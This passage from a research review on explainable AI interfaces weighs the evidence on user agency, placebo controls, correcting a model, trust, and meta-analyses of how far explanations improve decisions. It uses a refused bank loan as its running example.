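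These comments are useful for improving an interface, but they cannot show that agency improved anyone's understanding. The study had no comparison group with a fixed explanation, and users who answered the exercise questions may have learned as much from the content as from the freedom to choose it. The task was also undemanding. The model used a standard dataset of iris flowers with only four features, and no participant had anything to lose from a wrong output.

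Speckmann and colleagues state that interactivity fosters a sense of agency, which in turn promotes trust and understanding. They cite Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment, among other works, but the benefit in that experiment could have come from either extra information or a feeling of control. Kölmel and colleagues ruled out extra information as an explanation in their experiment and found that control only made people more frustrated.

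Adenuga and Dodge suggest that this may be because the first few controls increase users' sense of agency, but further ones eventually overwhelm them, so that sense levels off or falls. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on where the turning point lies. If they are right, adding a slider for every setting may reduce users' sense of agency.

### Feeling in control without being in control

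People can feel in control of something they don't affect. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied this with Twitter feeds. Some participants had a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but put them in random order. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the results did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves.

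A later experiment, reported in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect. The analysis covered 762 people, drawn from a random sample of American households, who browsed a feed for one minute with a working slider, a fake slider, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, between people with a working slider and people with a randomly ordered feed and no slider. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on the same scale.

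The fake slider affected only the people who used it, who were 28% of those who had it. Using it raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and people who felt more in control were slightly more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues think this happened because users expected the slider to improve the feed. They found no sign that merely having a control on the screen made people more satisfied.

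They also suggest that the earlier effect was so large because Vaccaro's participants saw ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider showed them new posts. This would have been a real benefit, while participants in the later experiment could get more posts by scrolling. Follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users also found only small effects. Designers therefore shouldn't count on a fake control making people much happier.

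Adenuga and Dodge nevertheless see a use for what they call illusory agency, in which the screen shows users' input taking effect but the input does not change the underlying algorithm. Game designers do this to let players feel free without disrupting a fixed story, and some pedestrian-crossing and lift buttons work similarly. Adenuga and Dodge would restrict it to low-stakes situations in which a system cannot act on a user's input, such as training environments. To avoid deceiving users, they would also use it only to supplement real control.

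These limits may not be enough, because the illusion works by giving users a false belief. Hsu and colleagues think fake controls on social media are rarely ethical, but they allow exceptions that users would probably endorse, such as a platform ignoring requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. They also point to the legal risk. Facebook let people restrict data sharing to "Friends Only" but still shared the data with apps that those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

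The objection is even stronger for explanations, whose purpose is to give people accurate beliefs about a model. Suppose the bank gave applicants a slider labelled "importance of missed payments" that changed a chart but not their score. An applicant who moved it and was still refused might conclude that missed payments had not affected the decision, or, like Vaccaro's participants, that they had used the slider badly. Telling applicants that the slider doesn't affect their score would remove the deception, but if the benefit comes from what users expect, it would probably remove most of the benefit too.

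A feeling of control can also change behaviour when the control is real. Hsu and colleagues cite research by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) in which people with finer control over how they shared personal information shared more of it. Someone who can choose among four explanation methods might similarly feel in charge of a decision without having examined it any more closely.

### Correcting the model

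Explanations can show users what is wrong with a model, and users may then want to fix it. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) tested how people react when they can or cannot fix a model. In each of two experiments, 180 people imagined sorting their boss's emails, and a model labelled 20 emails as about hockey or baseball. Half the participants saw the three words that had most influenced each label. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the labels, and a third named three words the model should use instead.

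The first experiment used a weak model with an accuracy of 76.5%. Explanations made people more frustrated with the model and less trusting of it, while giving feedback had the opposite effect, so an explanation without any opportunity for feedback was the worst combination. The statistical test found no significant interaction between explanations and feedback, so the experiment does not show that the lack of feedback made explanations frustrating. In their comments, participants mostly blamed the quality of the model, which the explanations had exposed.

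With a better model (94.4% accurate), neither explanations nor feedback significantly affected frustration. But people who had to name useful words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend offering explanations and feedback together. This is sensible for a weak model, though people in the first experiment were least frustrated when they could give feedback and saw no explanation.

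Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would learn from their feedback after the twentieth email, but never applied the feedback during the experiments. Participants answered the questions without seeing an updated model, so giving feedback made them less frustrated with the weak model even though it had not changed the model. The experiments do not show how people react when they see that their corrections have no effect. They would probably be disappointed, since participants rated the ability to give feedback above 6 out of 7 in importance and generally expected the model to improve.

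Even among people who gave the weak model no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong earlier. Some believed such programs simply get better with use. An interface should therefore tell users whether and when anyone will act on their corrections.

After the experiments, the researchers applied each participant's feedback to see whether it would have helped. They added the corrected labels to the training data. They also raised the weight of each suggested word by 20% for the sport the participant had chosen and lowered it by 20% for the other.

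| Model | Original accuracy | With participants' labels | With participants' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, trained on 16 emails | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong, trained on 200 emails | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The difference in benefit is unsurprising, because twenty extra labels more than doubled the weak model's training data but increased the strong model's by only a tenth. Feedback from people who had seen explanations was no more useful than feedback from people who had not. Some earlier evidence that explanations lead to better feedback comes from EluciDebug, a system that Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015. Its users understood and corrected its mistakes better than users of a system without explanations or word-level feedback. Because the systems differed in both features, the ability to suggest words may account for much of the advantage.

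Each sports email has a correct category, and participants had no reason to give false feedback. A bank could not let applicants correct its model this way, because they would all benefit if missed payments counted for less. Loan officers who see which borrowers repay are better placed to suggest changes to the model, while applicants need a way to correct the data about themselves.

### Acting outside the interface

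People often care most about controlling what happens to them next, which usually depends on something other than the explanation. *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023) used 11 surveys of the field to match the information in explanations to the actions users could take in response. It identified ten categories of information but only seven ways to interact with an explanation system and six actions outside it, such as contesting a decision or requesting an audit. At most two papers mentioned explanations that covered responsibility for the model. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know whom to contact, which a feature attribution does not include.

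More control for one person can also mean less for another. Adenuga and Dodge imagine a ride-sharing service that lets drivers reject riders. Drivers gain control, but riders may wait longer, perhaps because of where they live or what their name suggests about their background. Telling riders about each rejection would give them grounds for a complaint, though it would not get them a car, and a pattern across many riders could reveal discrimination that no single rider would notice.

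Workers at Shipt, a grocery delivery service, gained some control by combining their information after the company replaced a transparent method of calculating pay with an opaque algorithm. They anonymously submitted screenshots of their pay histories to a tool outside the company's app, built for research by Calacci and Pentland (2022), which combined the data and showed them how their pay had changed. Adenuga and Dodge add that similar events at DoorDash, another delivery company, led to changes in its pay and tipping model and to a class-action lawsuit.

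## How far the supporting studies agree

Speckmann and colleagues cite eight works for their recommendations. Five are literature reviews. The other three collected new data: Ramon and colleagues' preference survey, Herm and colleagues' rating experiments, and a survey in Wanner, Herm and colleagues' *A social evaluation of the perceived goodness of explainability in machine learning* (2022). All three recorded people's preferences or their ratings of what they saw, but none tested what people understood or whether they made better decisions.

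| Recommendation | Source | Kind of evidence | Outcome measured | Bearing on the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and interactive | Miller | Review of how people explain things to each other | None for users of a model | Supports it indirectly |
| Contrastive and interactive | Mueller and colleagues | Review of psychology and XAI | Various | Supports it, mainly through theory |
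| Contrastive and interactive | Wanner and colleagues | Rating survey | Perceived explainability | Does not test it |
| Low to medium complexity | Ali and colleagues | Review of 410 articles | Various | Qualifies it: content should depend on the user |
| Low to medium complexity | Herm and colleagues | Rating experiments | Perceived explainability | Qualifies it: amount of information not varied |
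| Low to medium complexity | Ramon and colleagues | Preference survey | Choice between explanations | Supports "medium", contradicts "low" |
| Sense of agency | Bertrand and colleagues | Review of 48 user studies | Usefulness, performance, time, mental effort | Qualifies it: interaction has costs too |
| Sense of agency | Burton and colleagues | Review of 61 articles | Willingness to use algorithms | Qualifies it: control is one theme of five |
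| Relevant but sufficient | Miller | Review, as above | None for users of a model | Supports selection indirectly |
| Relevant but sufficient | Mueller and colleagues | Review, as above | Various | Supports it, but found no tests of clearly deficient explanations |
| Perceived as trustworthy | Wanner and colleagues | Rating survey | Perceived explainability and trustworthiness | Supports it, by correlation only |

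Some of these works are evidence for or against recommendations that Speckmann and colleagues do not cite them for. Ramon's respondents preferred rankings to counterfactuals for approved loans, and Herm's participants rated "why" explanations above "why not" ones. Both results are evidence against contrast, though the studies are listed under complexity. Bertrand's review, listed under agency, is the most direct evidence among the eight works for interaction. It also found that interactive explanations take longer to use, which counts against them if the aim is to limit complexity.

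The sources are not fully independent either. Herm and Heinrich worked on two of the three user studies, and Janiesch co-wrote both Wanner's survey and the list. The list therefore relies on fewer separate research groups than the number of citations suggests, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

### Wanner and colleagues' survey

Speckmann and colleagues cite a survey by Wanner and colleagues to support their advice on contrast and interaction, and as the only source for their advice that explanations should, above all, seem trustworthy. Wanner and colleagues applied six common machine-learning algorithms to four benchmark datasets and asked potential end users to rate several factors that might make a model seem well explained. Trustworthiness was the most important factor and correlated strongly with perceived explainability. The ratings also depended on the type of problem.

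The survey varied the algorithm and the dataset but not contrast or interaction, so its results can't show whether either one helps. The citation may refer to the paper's discussion of earlier work.

The result for trustworthiness is a correlation between ratings. Someone who likes what they see may rate it as both trustworthy and well explained, without either judgement causing the other. The correlation also doesn't show what a designer should change. If the bank printed a seal of approval on its refusal letters, applicants might rate its explanations as more trustworthy and better overall without knowing any more about why the bank refused them.

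The finding that results depend on the problem is probably the more useful one, because Herm and colleagues' ratings also changed between heart disease and brain scans. A ranking of models by explainability on one problem may not hold for another.

### What explanations add to an AI's advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, uses a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles to estimate how much explanations improve decisions on average. None of the eight works makes such an estimate. In each study, separate groups of people made decisions that were either right or wrong. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict a model's output, so the results concern decisions and not understanding.

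The analysis expresses each result as a standardised mean difference:

*g* = (mean accuracy with explanations − mean accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation

A small correction prevents overestimates in small samples. The last column of the table gives *I*², the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't account for.

| Explained AI support compared with | Participants | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval | *I*² |
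|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 86% |
| AI support without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 50% |

If people's accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would raise it by about 8 points and an effect of 0.09 by a little over 1 point. The larger effect includes the benefit of getting any advice at all, while the smaller one is only what the explanations add.

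Haag concludes that the benefit varies a lot with the setting. This is clearly true of the comparison with no support, where the results stayed almost as varied after three extreme ones were removed. It is less clear for the comparison with unexplained AI support, where removing five extreme results gave an effect of 0.10 and lowered *I*² to 15%. Removing extreme results makes any set of studies look more consistent, but the remaining results seem to agree on a small gain.

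Even that gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poorly described random assignment or from excluding participants after assigning them to groups. Buçinca and colleagues excluded low scorers only from the groups with AI support, which can inflate a result. The table shows the gain over unexplained AI support, first by risk of bias and then by type of explanation.

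| Studies | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The effect grew with the risk of bias, and the differences between the three levels were significant (*p* = 0.02). Haag also calls the effect in the middle group ("some concerns") significant, although its interval includes zero. Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk of bias, but without them the overall effect dropped to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. In the comparison with no support, by contrast, studies with a low risk of bias reported a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37).

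So the better studies can't rule out that explanations add nothing to accuracy. They do make a large average benefit unlikely.

### What the comparison of explanation types can show

Haag tested whether the size of the effect depended on the type of explanation and found no significant difference among the three types (*p* = 0.49). If all three were equally effective, differences at least as large as those in the table would occur about half the time.

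This does not show that the types are equally effective. The interval for counterfactuals runs from a moderate harm to a gain more than twice the overall average. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives attributions an advantage of 0.13 over counterfactuals, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.38. Attributions could therefore be better by several times the average benefit of explanations, or somewhat worse. Attributions are the only type with a significant effect, but their estimate is also more precise than the other two, so this does not show that they work better. The relevant test is the one that compares the types directly.

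The result is also weak evidence about whether contrast helps. Haag grouped contrastive "why not" explanations with feature attributions, and the counterfactual group includes anchors, which describe what keeps an output the same. This grouping could hide a real advantage of contrast. The comparison is also mostly between studies, so the tasks and participants differ along with the explanation types.

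An average can also hide opposite effects. Haag suggests that an explanation works when its form fits the task, so the same type could help in one task and hinder in another. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Facilities* (Herm, 2023) offers some support. This later study measured the mental effort that Herm and colleagues had only assumed, and found that it correlated with people's performance and the time they took. Explanations of single outputs performed best. In Haag's account of the experiment, which used medical images, "why" and "why not" explanations were associated with less effort and better performance than "how" and "how to" explanations. A hypothetical change to the input probably distracts someone who has to classify an image quickly, but it may be the most useful part of an explanation for a refused applicant.

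Given the non-significant result, designers cannot currently pick a type of explanation and expect better decisions from that choice alone. Haag did not test whether the gain depended on length, interaction or the user's control, so the meta-analysis does not address most of the listed recommendations. It also covers accuracy only while people have support. Buçinca and colleagues found better decisions after the support had ended, which is a different outcome, so Haag's average is not evidence against their finding.

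### Trust and perceived understanding

The evidence linking explanations to trust is more consistent, but the link is weaker than the phrase "above all, trustworthy" might suggest. In *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), which they describe as moderate. Squaring it gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability would account for roughly 4% of the differences in trust.

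Factors other than explanations must account for most of the other 96% of the variation in trust. In one study that Atf and Lewis review, residents of a district in Vienna used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool largely because researchers rather than a company had built it.

New studies still rely on self-reports. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, with and without a language model's written explanation of the chart. The written explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios and were largest for people with the least experience of such charts.

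The study by Truss and colleagues is good evidence that people want help with reading charts. It also complicates the advice to keep explanations simple, because adding words made the explanations seem easier. But they did not test whether participants understood the models any better. Perceived understanding has been a poor guide to actual understanding in several experiments, including van der Waa's, where the two were unrelated.

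### Learning from feedback

People may fail to benefit from explanations because experiments give them no way to find out when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, explored this possibility by re-analysing 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. Only 10 of these studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

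Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which compares people using an AI with whichever does better alone, the people or the AI.

| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

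The negative figure is compatible with Haag's small gain because the two analyses use different baselines. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, people alone 70%, people with the AI's advice 78%, and people with advice and explanations 80%. Explanations improve accuracy by 2 percentage points, which Haag would count as a gain. Synergy is still negative because the AI alone is more accurate than people using its advice and explanations.

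Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability, but this claim is stronger than their data support. Their positive estimate is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for several other characteristics. Van der Waa's participants also got feedback during practice, but explanations did not significantly improve their decisions, though that experiment was small.

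The idea is still plausible, and it affects how much the existing evidence can show. Most experiments last one session, with a median of 30 cases in this collection, while a loan officer may use the same model for years. But the officer's feedback would be slow and incomplete. A borrower may take years to default, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

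### Trust and responsibility as side effects

An explanation can help people spot a mistake but also make them less inclined to look for one. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for both effects in an experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could then revise their answer after seeing an AI's advice. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered the data on some cars so that half its advice was wrong. Participants got no feedback.

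The main outcome was how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the results. The researchers then estimated how these ratings were connected.

| Path from perceived transparency | Calculation | Effect on adopting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
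| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | −0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted less wrong advice. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, both of which went with adopting more wrong advice, and overall they adopted more of it. They also adopted more right advice (a total effect of 0.174), so perceived transparency seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general. Explanations had the same effect in He and colleagues' loan experiment.

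The experiment is weaker evidence about explanations themselves. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility without assigning them. People who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent afterwards to make sense of what they had done. Explanations raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, and multiplying this by the total effect of 0.173 gives about 0.03. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which is not significant with 200 people.

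The direct benefit is the least certain of the three paths (*p* = 0.045). It appears only when the analysis holds trust and responsibility constant, which a designer can't do. If the estimates are right, designers would need to explain a model without making it seem more trustworthy.

### Differences between users and tasks

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging over people who want different things. Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked 698 people to imagine one of six situations and rank six explanations of the AI's output. The situations were a refused loan, a delayed arrival predicted by a driving app, a good or bad medical result, and a film recommendation that was welcome or unwelcome. The explanations for the loan would look like this:

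- Complete: every factor behind the refusal.
- Counterfactual: what would have got you the loan.
- Contrast with another person: how you differ from someone who got it.
- Contrast with your past: what has changed since you last got one.
- Two comparisons with a similar person who was also refused, one short and one detailed.

Overall, people ranked the complete explanation highest on every quality, including how understandable, useful and trustworthy it was. This counts against both contrast and selection as general rules. For the loan, however, people preferred the counterfactual and the contrast with another person. Two other comparisons did about as well as the complete explanation: one with the user's normal journey for the late arrival, and one with a healthier person for the bad diagnosis.

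These results fit Ramon and colleagues' survey better than they might seem to. In that survey, counterfactuals did far better for refused loans than for approved ones, although they were not clearly ahead for refused loans. Both studies suggest that people are most interested in a contrast when they have lost something and might be able to get it back.

People in the same situation also disagreed. In their written comments, 14 participants disliked comparisons with other people, 13 disliked comparisons of any kind, and 17 liked being compared with someone similar. Participants with more education found the complete explanation more understandable. But most effects of personal traits were small, so a system that chose explanations by age or education would often choose badly, and asking users would probably work better.

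About a fifth of participants judged an explanation by whether it mentioned a feature that they already considered important. One participant in the loan group wrote, "Income matters." People who judge this way would favor an explanation that matches their beliefs even if the model had ignored income, though the reaction is sensible for someone who knows how banks work. Ahn and colleagues measured only opinions and told participants to assume that the AI was accurate, so their results can't show how often this would mislead people.

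### Explanations that misdescribe the model

No item on Speckmann and colleagues' list requires an explanation to be true to the model. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, "We refused your application instead of approving it because you have been in your job for 2 years and not 5." This explanation is contrastive, short and apparently relevant. A chat window could let the applicant ask about it, and many applicants would find it believable. But it is false. With 5 years in the job the score would be 34, still short of 40, so the applicant could wait three years and be refused again.

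Speckmann and colleagues may have assumed that the explanations would be true, since their prototype uses established methods. But those methods often approximate the model, and the approximation can be poor. Leaving truth out of the list is odd given its sources, because the list covers Grice's maxims of quantity and relation but not his maxim of quality, which is to say only what you have evidence for.

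Baer and colleagues' experiment with highlighted line charts shows how much correctness can matter. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the labels of another 20 without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the decisive region | Labels predicted correctly | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
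| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did worse with 70% overlap than with full overlap, by 14.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). The result for 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit both a 15-point loss and a tiny gain. Reducing overlap from 70% to 55% made little difference, probably because people were already close to guessing.

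With fully correct highlights, some people predicted very well and others stayed near chance, a split that the averages don't show. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than three quarters of the labels right. Less correct explanations therefore seem to have prevented people from working out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct highlights, most people failed to name the pattern, so correctness is necessary here but far from sufficient.

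This may help to explain why earlier studies disagree. Baer and colleagues describe three experiments in which plainly wrong explanations made people perform worse. In other studies, which compared real explanation methods, correctness scores were not clearly related to how well people did. Baer and colleagues point out that the real methods also differed in appearance and complexity, and often differed only slightly in correctness. Their own results suggest another reason, which is that if two methods both fall below the level of correctness at which people can learn the rule, the more correct one will help no more than the other.

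The charts were artificial, with no real model behind them, and participants had no other knowledge to judge the explanations by. A doctor might notice that an explanation highlights the wrong part of a scan, but a refused applicant, much like Baer's participants, has no such check.

### Where the recommendations conflict

The recommendations can also conflict, and the list has no rule for choosing between them. The clearest conflict is between interaction and brevity. A chat can show one short answer at a time and still take a long time overall, as the GPT-4 chat did in He and colleagues' experiment. Whether the chat counts as a simple explanation depends on whether the designer measures one answer or the whole session.

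Xuan and colleagues point out in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* that users of an interactive explanation can look for what they need, so the designer doesn't have to list every omission. This works for people who know what they are missing, but Xuan found in other experiments that many don't.

Brevity also conflicts with sufficiency. Three features are needed to guarantee the applicant's refusal, so a limit of two would rule out a logically sufficient explanation. The same conflict appeared in Ahn and colleagues' study, where participants found it harder to separate important from unimportant information in the complete explanation than in most of the shorter ones, yet said the complete one helped them most to understand the decision.

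Contrast has a similar drawback, because it leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. An applicant who learns only that a debt of 6 would have been enough may tell this to a friend who has the same debt, job history and missed payment but an income of 20. The friend would score 40 − 18 + 8 − 10 = 20, and the bank would refuse them. The statement was true and useful for the applicant, but it didn't mention that it depended on their income.

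Following the advice to make explanations seem trustworthy can defeat their purpose. Participants in Smith-Renner's study rightly trusted a weak model less after seeing which words it relied on. A designer whose main goal was perceived trustworthiness would count that explanation as a failure and might replace it with something vaguer.

Giving users agency could in principle help with the problem Matschak and colleagues describe, since people who feel responsible for a decision may check it more carefully. The researchers suggest having users record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, reminding them that the final decision is theirs, and asking them to justify any change of mind. They have not tested these measures, and each adds work for the user, although the explanation is supposed to be simple. Users may also not enjoy the extra responsibility. In Buçinca and colleagues'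 experiment, people felt less competent when the foil was their own choice than when it was predicted.
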